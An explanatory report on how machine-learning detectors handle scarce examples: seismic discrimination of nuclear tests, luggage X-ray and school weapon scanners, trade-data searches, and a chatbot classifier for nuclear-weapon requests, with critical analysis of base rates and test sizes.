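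These figures only approximate detection rates for explosions, because Jemberie assumed that the deeper events were earthquakes and the shallower ones explosions. Earthquakes can also be shallow, and estimates of depth are uncertain. Half of the 3,800 shallow training signals came from a computer simulation that left out the scattering of waves by small irregularities in the rock. Some of the errors may therefore come from the labels or the simulation. At face value, the figures mean that an alarm multiplies the odds of an explosion by only about 3.6 (62% divided by 17%).

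### Six numbers for each event

A simpler statistical method has done better on larger explosions. *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (Hoggard et al., 2024) starts from an event's moment tensor, a set of six numbers that describes how the rock deformed at the source. Seismologists estimate the tensor by finding the rock movement that would best reproduce the recorded waves.

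Hoggard's team scales the six numbers to remove the size of the movement and keep only its pattern. Each event then becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space. Earthquakes gather in one part of the surface and explosions in another. The team found that these clusters are stretched in some directions, so it fitted elliptical clusters instead of the round ones used in earlier methods. For a new event, the method calculates how likely each cluster is to produce a point at that position, then uses those likelihoods to calculate the probability that the event was an explosion.

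The researchers applied the method to 140 known explosions and 1,149 earthquakes, mostly from the western United States. According to the Royal Astronomical Society, the share of explosions classified correctly rose from 82% to 99%, so misses fell from about 25 to two. Those two were Crowdie, a nuclear test on 5 May 1983, and DAG-1, a chemical explosion in a deep borehole on 20 July 2018. The method also classified 98% of the earthquakes correctly and identified all six North Korean tests.

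This method has far less to learn than a neural network. The physics has already reduced each event to six numbers, so 140 explosions are enough to describe a cluster fairly well. The North Korean result is more convincing than the 99%, because those tests took place on another continent. But there were only six tests, too few to establish a high detection rate.

Hoggard and colleagues present the method as a quick way to dismiss events that are clearly not explosions, for use alongside other methods. The results do not support the suggestion in the society's announcement that secret underground tests "could now be a thing of the past". The P/S ratio had already separated the North Korean tests from earthquakes, and a 2% error rate would produce about 200 false alarms for every 10,000 earthquakes.

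The method also needs an accurate moment tensor. In Eos's *Scientists gain a new tool to listen for nuclear explosions* (2024), Hoggard warned that the tensors can contain errors. Vipul Silwal, a seismologist who was not involved, wanted a test on simulated events, because researchers only assume that every event listed as an earthquake is one. For events below about magnitude 3.5, the long, slow waves that seismologists use to calculate the tensor are often too weak to detect. A small or muffled test could fall in that range, where seismologists would have to rely mostly on the P/S ratio and networks like Kong's.

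### Can chemical explosions stand in for nuclear ones?

A chemical explosion is a reasonable surrogate for a nuclear one because it also pushes the rock outward suddenly. If the S waves in hard rock come largely from movement along cracks, as the Nevada experiments suggest, they depend heavily on the surrounding rock and not only on what exploded. The Nevada site is particularly useful because researchers can compare chemical explosions there with old US nuclear tests at the same site. Sandia National Laboratories' *Earthquake or underground explosion?* describes six of these chemical explosions in granite and four in dry, loose ground.

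But the surrogates are smaller than most nuclear tests and were recorded by closer stations. The largest explosion in Kong's data was nearly four magnitude units smaller than North Korea's 2017 test, and every station was within 250 km. A monitoring agency may have to use stations a thousand kilometres away, where the highest frequencies have faded. Kong's team measured the P/S ratio at 10–18 hertz, while Walter's team used 2–4 hertz for North Korea. A network trained on nearby chemical explosions could therefore learn to rely on parts of the signal that never reach a distant station.

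Hoggard's method put nearly all the explosions in one group, although the set included both nuclear and chemical ones. One of its two misses was a chemical explosion from the Nevada experiments, but a single miss is too little evidence to show that chemical explosions differ from nuclear ones.

The most direct check would be to train a model on chemical explosions alone and test it on nuclear ones from a region it had not seen. Kong's experiment used no nuclear explosions, and Barama's 2023 study did the reverse, training a network on nuclear explosions and testing it on the chemical ones from Nevada. Until someone runs the direct check with enough nuclear tests, chemical explosions are best used to find out which features still work in a new region. Detection rates measured on them can't be assumed to hold for nuclear tests.

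## How well do trained models detect weapons and weapons development?

Developers of weapon detectors can produce many real examples, because a tester can carry a gun past a camera or pack a knife in a suitcase a hundred times in an afternoon. Nobody can set off a nuclear explosion or start a secret weapons programme just to test a detector, and few such programmes exist. Requests to a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon are easy to imitate, but few people outside the companies that run chatbots ever see a real one.

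### A million bags

In *SIXray* (2019), Miao, Xie and colleagues released 1,059,231 X-ray scans of luggage from several subway stations. Security inspectors had noted which scans contained a prohibited item, and only 8,929 (0.84%) did. The items included 3,131 guns, 3,961 pairs of pliers and 983 pairs of scissors. X-rays pass through everything in a bag, so its contents overlap in the image, and a network has to distinguish a gun from the objects above and below it.

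To measure how rarity affects performance, the team made three versions of the data, with 10, 100 and 1,000 harmless scans for every scan with a prohibited item. They trained several networks on 80% of each version and tested them on the rest. For each kind of item, they ranked the test scans by the network's score, worked down the list and calculated the precision at each scan that contained the item. The mean of these figures is the average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking. The table shows the results for DenseNet, a standard image network.

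| Item | 10 harmless scans per positive | 100 per positive | 1,000 per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 87.4% | 83.2% | 75.0% |
| Knife | 87.7% | 77.2% | 65.6% |
| Wrench | 64.2% | 37.7% | 23.6% |
| Pliers | 87.6% | 62.7% | 18.1% |
| Scissors | 60.0% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Mean | 77.4% | 57.2% | 39.3% |

The mean fell from 77% in the first version to 57% in the second. Both versions contain the same prohibited items, so a shortage of positive examples cannot explain the drop. Every extra harmless scan is another chance for a harmless bag to outrank a dangerous one. In the last version, the team kept only 1,000 of the positive scans. This made positive scans rarer and also cut the number of positive training examples about ninefold, so the results cannot show how much of the further drop each change caused.

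The number of examples also doesn't explain the differences between items. Pliers were the most common item, yet their score fell the most, while the score for guns fell little. Guns probably have a more distinctive outline, and outline matters a good deal in X-ray images because they show little surface texture.

Miao and colleagues' remedy uses information from a network's later layers to filter clutter out of earlier ones, and during training it ignores harmless scans that the network already scores as harmless. With 1,000 harmless scans for every positive one, it raised DenseNet's mean score from 39.3% to 48.4%. About two-thirds of that gain came from scissors, whose score rose from 14.2% to 44.3%. But if the 1,000 positive scans were drawn at random, the test set would contain only about 22 scans with scissors. The new method also scored higher on scissors at 1,000 to 1 than at 100 to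 1 (28.8%), and luck is the most likely reason, because the task had become harder.

The team split the scans at random, so the scores apply only to stations that also supplied training data. The labels also depend on what the inspectors found, so if a network detected a knife that an inspector had missed, the detection would count as an error.

Newer collections have more positive examples. *PIDray* (2022) has over 47,000 scans with prohibited items, about five times as many as SIXray, and marks the exact outline of each item. It also describes a collection in which 12,683 of 32,253 scans contain prohibited items. That collection is useful for training, but precision measured on it would far overstate precision at a real checkpoint, where perhaps one bag in a thousand contains such an item.

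### Scanners at the door

Evolv makes scanners that people walk through without emptying their pockets. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields, and a model trained on roughly 50,000 scans classifies objects as weapons or everyday items such as phones. The scanners check 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings, according to company figures in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

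In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, took a seven-inch knife past one of these scanners and later stabbed a classmate. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If that means the scanners flagged half of all unarmed students, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

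The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the FTC, the scanners had missed weapons in several schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. Evolv agreed to a settlement that forbids unsupported claims about accuracy and lets some schools cancel their contracts. By then the company had introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It warned customers that this setting would cause more false alarms and still miss some knives, and advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand.

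New York police tried AI-powered weapons scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. Police would not say whether the knives were illegal. If all 12 were illegal, about 9% of the alarms were justified.

The scanners found no guns, but this shows very little about how well they detect them, because a scanner that missed every gun would have produced the same result. By the rule of three, fewer than about one in 900 of the people scanned had a gun that the scanner could detect. The police could have measured the detection rate by sending officers through with guns, but they released only four sentences about the trial.

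### From a bag of crisps to an armed response

Cameras can detect weapons without a checkpoint, but only weapons in plain sight. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches security footage for objects that look like guns. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, have used it since 2023. The district says it runs on more than 7,000 cameras, while the state's inspector general for education puts the number at 9,500. If each camera produced one false alert a year, the district would get at least 19 a day.

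On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the events that followed, and the inspector general's findings and a later lawsuit provide the other details.

At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued an alert about something in Allen's hand. The software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to the lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it. The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Banner's report on the inspector general's findings.

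Between 7:05 and 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it. Under the district's rules, no one should have acted on the alert after that. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations only for information.

But the school's principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could easily miss the text message announcing a cancellation. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. The principal sent a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active, according to *Omnilert*, an account by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. School hours were over, so the officer called the local police station.

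The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police could not have known from that description that safety staff had dismissed the alarm 17 minutes earlier. Allen told The Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the Doritos bag. In November 2026, he and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials.

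The software raised a false alarm, and human reviewers caught the mistake in two minutes. The police came anyway because the alert was still circulating among people who weren't involved in the review. A better classifier would have prevented this incident, but at this base rate it would still raise false alarms, and any of them could bring the police in the same way.

The inspector general also provided the best independent figures on a deployed system. Omnilert's monitoring staff discarded 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a necessary call. This is a harsh measure of the software, because some of the other alerts showed replica guns, which are very hard to tell from real ones on camera. Even so, if scores like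 the alleged 90% are common among the forwarded alerts, those scores are very poorly calibrated.

### The guns that cameras miss

Baltimore County's figures cover only false alarms. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. Omnilert's system was running but raised no alarm. The company told Undark that the gun was never in view of a camera running the software. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in 2026, alleging that it had not properly disclosed limits such as camera placement, lighting and distance.

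If Omnilert's explanation is right, the network never received a picture of the gun, so it did not misclassify anything. A school cares about the share of armed attackers that the system catches in time. That share depends on where the cameras are and how long the gun is visible, which a laboratory test on pictures of guns does not measure.

Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapon detector works in schools or elsewhere. The available numbers are mostly counts of successes. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, and *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system found six real firearms. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of guns each system missed. TechSpot reported that after software in a Florida school mistook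 a clarinet for a gun and the school went into lockdown, the district called the technology an effective deterrent but gave no figures on confirmed threats.

A request for bids in Kansas required software to detect at least 90% of visible, unholstered guns with no more than 5% false positives, according to The Sentinel (2026). The false-positive limit is ambiguous. If it means that no more than 5% of alerts may be false, the software needs a precision of at least 95%, which Baltimore County's system does not approach. If it means that the software may flag up to 5% of harmless objects, almost any product would pass, and staff would be overwhelmed with alerts. ZeroEyes does not publish its false alert rate, so outsiders can't check whether it meets the limit under either reading.

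The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) concluded that no system in use or under consideration in the state could identify weapons with complete accuracy, and that a person must therefore verify every alert. The Kenwood case suggests that everyone who received the alert must also be told the result of the check.

### Missile sites, trade records and scientific papers

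Large military sites are easier to search for than a secret programme, because they tend to follow a pattern. In 2017, Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used neural networks to search about 90,000 square kilometres of satellite images of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. Analysts needed about 60 hours to search the whole area by eye, but only about 42 minutes to check the places the networks had picked out, and they were about as accurate, at roughly 90%.

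Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but the experiment still shows a good way to divide the work between networks, which discarded most of the landscape, and people, who made the identifications. The experiment also depended on China having built enough missile sites to supply training examples, and on those sites having a recognisable layout, whereas a hidden enrichment plant may look like any other industrial building.

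Later researchers have tried to recognise materials instead of layouts. Natalie Klein's team at Los Alamos used images from an airborne sensor that records many wavelengths of light, which a network can use to identify what the ground or a building is made of. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2021), the team lacked labelled examples from every kind of weather, so it generated training examples from known physics and chemistry. The agency reports that the trained network accurately identified materials in real images, including some materials and conditions that were new to it, but gives no error rates. Finding a material is also not enough to identify a weapons programme, since most materials have innocent uses.

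Buyers of parts for a weapons programme may use front companies and forged documents, but the goods still pass through ordinary trade and leave records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes how the non-profit and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies spent two years applying machine learning to public trade data. The software produced 50 new leads from more than four million records. Automating data preparation saved hundreds of hours and helped the team identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual searches had.

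Analysts still had to investigate the leads, because an unusual pattern of trade is not proof of a crime. The team chose models by trying several on each problem, and it needed experts on nuclear trade to help with the choice. Trade patterns differ between regions, and some countries publish much less data than others, so a model that works on one country's records may not work on another's.

During the study, the US government added at least ten of the entities the project identified to an export control list. This is better evidence than most of these projects have, since the government presumably made its own assessment. It doesn't show what share of the 50 leads were correct, because the ten may have come from other parts of the project. It also doesn't show how many illicit buyers the software missed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's suggestion that proliferators may one day be unable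 to evade detection goes well beyond these results.

Scientific papers can also contain clues to weapons development, such as research that does not match what a country has declared to inspectors. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022) describes AJAX, a tool that adapts Google's language model BERT to answer questions about nuclear research. AJAX also retrieves the documents that support its answer, so an analyst can check the answer against them.

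Searching for passages about a piece of equipment avoids much of the scarcity problem, because the model can learn from a large scientific literature. It would have almost no positive examples if it had to label papers as belonging to a secret weapons programme. The analyst then decides what the passages mean. The tool can still miss relevant papers, and the laboratory gives no figure for how often it does.

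The same article describes an attempt to detect the theft of nuclear material from a plant that reprocesses used reactor fuel. The researchers built a virtual plant, simulated diversions of material and trained a model to recognise them in the plant's data. The results in simulation were encouraging, but Benjamin Wilson, a former international inspector on the team, thought it unlikely that anyone would use the approach soon.

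### Requests to a chatbot

In 2025, Anthropic built a classifier with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories to detect conversations in which someone seeks help with a nuclear weapon. Such people can be hard to tell from legitimate researchers, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out. The classifier also must not flag people who ask about nuclear power, medicine or arms control.

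NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that let them share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier.

The NNSA and Anthropic could not share real test cases because the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic revised the system and repeated the process.

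In this preliminary test, the classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. All its errors were therefore misses, so the 3.8% of prompts it mislabeled were 5.2% of the concerning prompts. This means that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, and a classifier that flagged every prompt would have been right about 73% of the time.

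If there were about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were concerning and 80 benign. With about 11 misses in 220, the lower confidence limit on the detection rate is around 92%, which is respectable. Zero false alarms in 80 is a much weaker result, because the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%. If one in 10,000 real conversations about nuclear topics is concerning, only about one alarm in 390 would be genuine at that rate, whereas all of them would be genuine if the rate were zero. The test cannot distinguish between these cases, so it does not support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would leave legitimate discussions alone.

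Even those limits are optimistic, because prompts generated from the same examples probably resemble one another, and Anthropic revised the classifier between rounds of testing.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to recognise them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This was a fairer trial than the synthetic test, but the testers wrote prompts that were meant to be concerning, and people who intend harm may write differently. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false alarm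 rate for it.

### How many cases stand behind each figure

The table compares the test cases for four of these systems. The SIXray row is based on the version with 100 harmless scans per positive, and the chatbot row is based on the estimates above.

| System | Known positive cases tested | Harmless cases tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gun detection in SIXray | About 630 real guns | About 179,000 real scans |
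| Evolv in the New York subway | 12 knives found, misses unknown | About 2,700 real passengers |
| Trade-data search | No complete list exists | Most of four million real records |
| Anthropic's classifier | About 220 synthetic prompts | About 80 synthetic prompts |

The score for guns in luggage is the most credible because the test included hundreds of real guns and a realistic proportion of harmless bags. The score applies to those subway stations, but it is little evidence of how well the model would work in airports.

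School camera systems could reach a similar standard with little testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system detects at least 90% of visible guns, as the Kansas request required, testers would need 29 staged trials without a miss. They would have to vary the camera, distance and lighting, and the result would still not cover guns that no camera can see. Districts could run these trials before signing a contract and count false alerts during the same period.

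Anthropic could measure its false alarm rate without any secret information. Nearly all of its real traffic is harmless, so its staff could review the flagged conversations and divide the number flagged by mistake by the total number of conversations. The detection rate is harder to measure because someone would have to search the conversations the classifier didn't flag for dangerous requests, which are rare and private.

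Investigators can follow up every lead from trade records and find out what share was sound. Calculating a detection rate would require a complete list of illicit buyers, which no government has.

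## What can make up for missing examples?

Developers can't collect more examples of nuclear explosions whenever they need them. They can create additional training examples from the records they have, or use data from events that are easier to observe, but each method replaces missing data with an assumption about what the missing event would look like.

### Altered copies of real records

Developers can create more training examples by altering the ones they have and keeping the labels, a practice known as data augmentation. A record of an explosion, for example, keeps its label if it starts two seconds earlier. From shifted copies, a network learns to ignore where the first wave falls in the recording. It learns to ignore overall strength from copies multiplied by a constant, and to find a pattern in a faint signal from copies with added noise. *SeisMoLLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025)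 gave every earthquake record in its training data a 40% chance of each of five changes: added noise, a time shift, a gap, a missing channel and a change of scale.

Developers also use augmentation to balance the classes. Kong and colleagues did this by cutting more pieces from each explosion record than from each earthquake record. *Deep Convolutional Autoencoders as Generic Feature Extractors in Seismological Applications* (2021) describes a similar step, with ten randomly timed cuts from each explosion record and four from each earthquake record. This produced 97,280 pieces from 9,728 explosion records, slightly more than the 94,580 for earthquakes.

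The 97,280 records still came from the same explosions as the original 9,728. Every shifted copy has the same charge, depth and rock as its original, and the same electrical hum from the instrument. Added noise can mask a fragile pattern such as the hum, which is probably part of the reason it helped in the vacuum-pump experiment at PNNL. But if every recorded explosion took place in granite, shifting the records can't give the network an example of an explosion in salt.

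Some alterations also leave a record physically inconsistent with its label. Thorossian (2026) warns in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* that turning a record upside down or reversing it in time may not be valid for every task. An explosion pushes the ground outward, so the first movement at every station should be away from the source. If a developer turns the record upside down, it shows an inward pull, as at the start of a cavity collapse, but is still labeled "explosion". Scaling can also fail, because a larger explosion produces a larger share of its energy at low frequencies. Multiplying a small explosion's record by 100 therefore does not give the record of a large one.

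### Giving rare events more weight

When explosions are vastly outnumbered, developers can multiply their penalty by a weight w:

loss = −w × Σ ln(s) over explosions − Σ ln(1 − s) over harmless signals,

where s is the model's score. In the earlier example of ten explosions in a million signals, w = 99,999 makes the two classes count equally. Resampling does much the same by showing the model each explosion many times or by leaving out most of the harmless signals. It also puts some explosions in every training batch, which weighting does not.

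Both methods distort the probabilities that the model gives. Take a group of signals that look alike to the model, and let p be the share of them that are explosions. The average weighted penalty for the group is

−w × p × ln(s) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − s),

and it is smallest when

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

Training with the weighted loss multiplies the model's estimated odds of an explosion by w. The signals flagged in the first example had a real probability of about 0.09%, or one in 1,112, of being explosions. With w = 99,999, a model that had learned perfectly from the weighted loss would score them at 98.9%. An analyst who read that score as a probability would be far too confident that a nuclear test had taken place.

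Developers can undo the distortion by dividing the odds by w again:

p = s / (s + w × (1 − s)).

This correction gives the right probability where explosions are as rare as they were in the data before weighting. If they are ten times rarer where the agency uses the model, the corrected probability will be about ten times too high, and nobody knows the true base rate of secret tests.

Weighting also adds no information about explosions. For a model flexible enough to fit the data, using the weight and raising an alarm at a score of 50% is equivalent to skipping the weight and raising an alarm at 0.001%. A large weight makes labelling mistakes more harmful, because one quarry blast mislabelled as a nuclear test counts as much as 99,999 earthquakes.

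A subtler version weights each training example by how typical it is of the place where the model will work. As Thorossian describes it, the ideal weight is the probability of meeting such a signal in use divided by its probability in the training data. Developers rarely know this ratio and have to estimate it, for example by training a second model to tell the two sets of signals apart. The method can give more influence to a few training records that resemble the new region, but it can't make up for having none.

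*PRIME-DP* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that something has to be done about imbalance. The team trained a large network on Chinese seismic records for several tasks, including naming the type of each event. Natural earthquakes made up 99.5% of the examples, and the team gave the rarer types no extra weight. The network's event-type labels were unusable. The team then turned to a small local data set with a better mix of events instead of reweighting the large one, so their work does not show how well reweighting would have done.

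### Chemical explosions in Nevada

The Source Physics Experiment supplied five of the explosions in Kong's training data, but its organisers were particularly interested in where an explosion's S waves come from.

*The Source Physics Experiment on Seismic Waves Generated by Explosions* (Walter, 2025) describes three phases of explosions, in water-soaked granite, dry loose sediment and dolomite. The dolomite phase is still to come. Within each phase, the laboratories vary the size and depth of the explosions but use the same borehole and network of stations. At any frequency, the strength of a recorded signal is roughly the product of three factors: the source, the path through the rock, and the ground and instrument at the station. When seismologists divide one explosion's record by another's from the same station, the last two factors cancel, so they can compare the sources alone.

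The existing models of explosions did not match these comparisons well. Explosions in dry sediment also gave weaker waves than those in granite, with less energy at high frequencies. The same explosive can therefore produce different signals in different kinds of rock, which is a risk for a network trained on explosions in only one. In favour of chemical surrogates, Walter reports that the chemical explosions and old nuclear tests both produced strong sideways motion close to the source, at 20–30% of the outward motion. According to *Chemical Explosion/Nuclear Explosion Equivalences and Differences as Identified in the Near-Field Data* (2019), how far the two kinds of explosion are equivalent is still a concern in this field.

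The third phase will compare explosions with earthquakes at the same spot. In 1993, a series of earthquakes shook Rock Valley, inside the Nevada test site, from a depth of only about 2 km. *Desert shake up* (Arena, 2025) reports that their signals resemble those of underground explosions. The laboratories plan to set off the equivalent of 1 ton of TNT at a depth of 1.8 km and 10 tons at 1.7 km in separate explosions, according to the conference abstract *SPE Rock-valley-direct-comparison Chemical Explosions*. The waves will follow nearly the same routes to the stations as the earthquake waves did, so differences in the records should come mostly from the sources. Drillers finished a test hole in June 2025, but *Jacob Gochenour* (2026), James Madison University's profile of a scientist on the project, still described the explosions as future work that September.

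### The tunnel explosion of 30 September 2026

A government can try to hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb inside a large underground chamber, which seismologists call a decoupled test. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and much of its shock wave travels to the seismometers. In a chamber, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently.

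Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold drop in ground motion lowers the reading by one unit. If a chamber weakened the waves fiftyfold, a test that would have measured magnitude 4.5 would measure about 2.8. At that size, earthquakes and quarry blasts are much more common, and the moment tensors that worked so well on larger explosions are hard to calculate.

On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off a chemical explosion in P Tunnel at the Nevada site to study this kind of muffling. NNSA (2026) said the data would help validate scientific models and refine detection algorithms. It also described decoupling as the method the US government believes China used for a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China has called that accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to create excuses for new American tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to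 detect nuclear*).

The explosion is part of a series that Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024) described in advance in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. They planned to set off three identical charges, each 13,580 kg of a standard military explosive, in the same tunnel complex. For the first explosion, on 18 October 2023, the team packed sand around the charge to leave no air gap between it and the rock. For the second, planned for 2026 and presumably the one in September, the charge would sit in a half-spherical chamber with a radius of 11 metres. The third, planned for 2027, would use a chamber with a radius of only 3.8 metres to partly muffle the explosion. Because the charges are identical and the surrounding rock is similar, most of the difference between the signals should come from the chamber.

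Besides using seismometers, the team measures sound in the air, electromagnetic pulses, weather and gases, and it mixes tracers into the charge to see how they seep out through the rock. A muffled explosion damages the rock less, which may change how gas escapes. Myers and colleagues want to know whether existing simulations predict the difference between muffled and unmuffled explosions, and whether they can identify the type of explosion by combining wave and gas measurements. Arena (2025) reports in *Explosive evidence* that the 2023 explosion has already led scientists to revise some of their ideas about how electromagnetic waves and carbon monoxide travel through the rock there.

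Three explosions, each with a different chamber, are far too few to train a classifier, and that was not their purpose. They are better suited to detecting errors in a simulation. But the same chamber may muffle chemical and nuclear explosions differently, because a nuclear explosion packs its energy into much less material and reaches much higher temperatures, while a chemical charge fills the chamber with gas. The laboratories chose this tunnel partly because its geology matches that of old nuclear tests at the site, and the records of those tests offer some check on the difference.

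### Sixty-six million simulated tests

Where the physics is well understood, developers can calculate what an instrument would record and train models on the results. A recent example concerns nuclear tests too small for seismometers to detect. Some experiments blow up plutonium inside a steel vessel and release as much nuclear energy as a few grams or kilograms of TNT. Inspectors allowed to visit afterwards could hold a detector next to the vessel and measure gamma rays from the radioactive debris inside.

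Could they work out from this how large the explosion had been? In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the atoms that split during the test. Their fragments, called fission products, emit gamma rays at known energies, so a larger explosion leaves stronger peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum. The team divides the height of each peak by that of a peak from plutonium-239, because this cancels most of the effect of where the debris has landed. Each ratio R then depends on the yield Y (the energy released) roughly as

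R = K × S × D × (r + c × Y / m).

Here m is the mass of plutonium, S describes how much the steel absorbs, D how much the fission product has decayed since the test, and r how much of that product was in the plutonium beforehand. K and c are known constants. An inspector who knew one ratio and all the other quantities could solve for Y. But a host country may not reveal how thick the vessel is, how much plutonium it held or when the test took place.

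Using many ratios helps because the unknown quantities affect them differently. For example, half of any barium-140 decays within 13 days, while half of any caesium-137 takes 30 years, so their ratio gives a clue to the date. The team used 82 ratios and had a model find the pattern.

To train the model, the researchers simulated 1.32 million combinations of 1,000 yields, 11 dates, 6 thicknesses of steel, 10 masses of plutonium and 2 shapes of the plutonium before the test. They calculated a spectrum for each combination at five measurement times and added random counting noise in ten different ways, which produced 66 million spectra. The best of six types of model was XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each one correcting the errors of those before it.

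On simulated spectra held out of training, the model was more than 95% accurate at judging whether a test had exceeded 1 kg of TNT, even for yields within 100 g of that limit. Errors were more common around a limit of 10 kg. The model wrongly reported a violation for 13% of the tests at 9 kg and missed 2% of the violations at 13 kg. Its estimates of the yield itself, between 1 g and 100 kg, were off by 12.4% on average.

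De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues had no real measurements to test the model on, and they do not expect governments to provide any soon. Their test data came from the same simulation as the training data. They kept the ten noisy versions of each spectrum together, so that no spectrum had versions in both the training and test sets. But the simulated yields are only about 2.3% apart, and a typical test spectrum would have had close neighbours in training with the same steel, plutonium and date. The scores therefore measure how well the model fills small gaps between cases in its training data.

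A model trained on yields from 10 g to 10 kg and tested on yields from 1 g to 100 kg gave accurate estimates within the training range but badly wrong ones outside it. The accuracy figures also exclude every spectrum in which the plutonium peak was too faint to detect, which was a quarter of the spectra for the smallest mass of plutonium.

A real vessel could differ from the simulated ones in ways that the simulations didn't cover, such as the type of steel or the make-up of the plutonium. The yield estimates also depended most on a gamma-ray peak at 511 keV. Anything that produces positrons adds to this peak, including natural background radiation, so a real measurement would need careful correction for background. The study is good evidence that the spectra contain enough information to recover the yield, but it can't show that a model trained this way would be right about a real test.

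Other researchers have been able to test a simulation-trained model on a few real events. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (Kong, Walter and colleagues, 2024) cites a network that learned from more than six million simulated ruptures off Chile and then successfully estimated the magnitudes of five real earthquakes. This is encouraging, though by the arithmetic for small tests, five successes out of five are compatible with a long-run success rate as low as 55%. Anthropic's synthetic questions about nuclear weapons had the same gap between generated and real cases.

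### Starting from a model trained on something else

Transfer learning takes a network trained on a task with plenty of data and adapts it to a task with few examples. Myren's team used it to adapt a network to Italian earthquakes. The hope is that most of what the network needs to learn, such as how to tell a wave from noise, is the same for both tasks.

PRIME-DP, the Chinese network whose answers about event type were unusable, shows how much this can help. From a first round of training on more than a million events, mostly earthquakes, it learned to find the arrival times of waves, judge whether the ground first moved up or down, and reconstruct the record it was given. Yu and colleagues then took 419 events from Inner Mongolia: 103 earthquakes, 244 explosions and 72 ground collapses. They used 251 for training and 168 for testing. They adjusted only the last part of the network, which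 has about 7,000 parameters, and decided each event's type by a vote across the stations that had recorded it.

The adapted network classified 160 of the 168 test events correctly (95.2%). A network without the first round of training got 67.5% right and misclassified every collapse as an explosion.

The gap between those two figures probably overstates the benefit. Both networks got the same 501 rounds of very small adjustments, which suits fine-tuning a trained network but may leave an untrained one far from finished. The problem was also fairly easy. Yu and colleagues point out that simply classifying every event shallower than 1 km as unnatural, without a network, would be right 87% of the time, although it can't distinguish explosions from collapses. The adapted network still misclassified some collapses as explosions, even when the records had the weak P waves and low frequencies typical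 of a collapse. All the events came from one region, so the 95.2% doesn't show how well the network would do in another country.

Keeping most of the network fixed was a reasonable precaution with so few events. When the team trained all 520,000 parameters of a smaller version, that network could reach 100% on its training events but scored 91% on the test.

The first round of training doesn't have to involve earthquakes. SeisMoLLM takes three layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on web pages, and adapts them to seismic records by training about a tenth of the new model's parameters. To test it with less data, Wang and colleagues trained it on 10% of a worldwide earthquake dataset. Its estimates of the direction an earthquake came from were off by an average of 26.1 degrees, compared with 39.8 degrees for the best competing model under the same conditions. Its magnitude estimates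 were no better than that model's.

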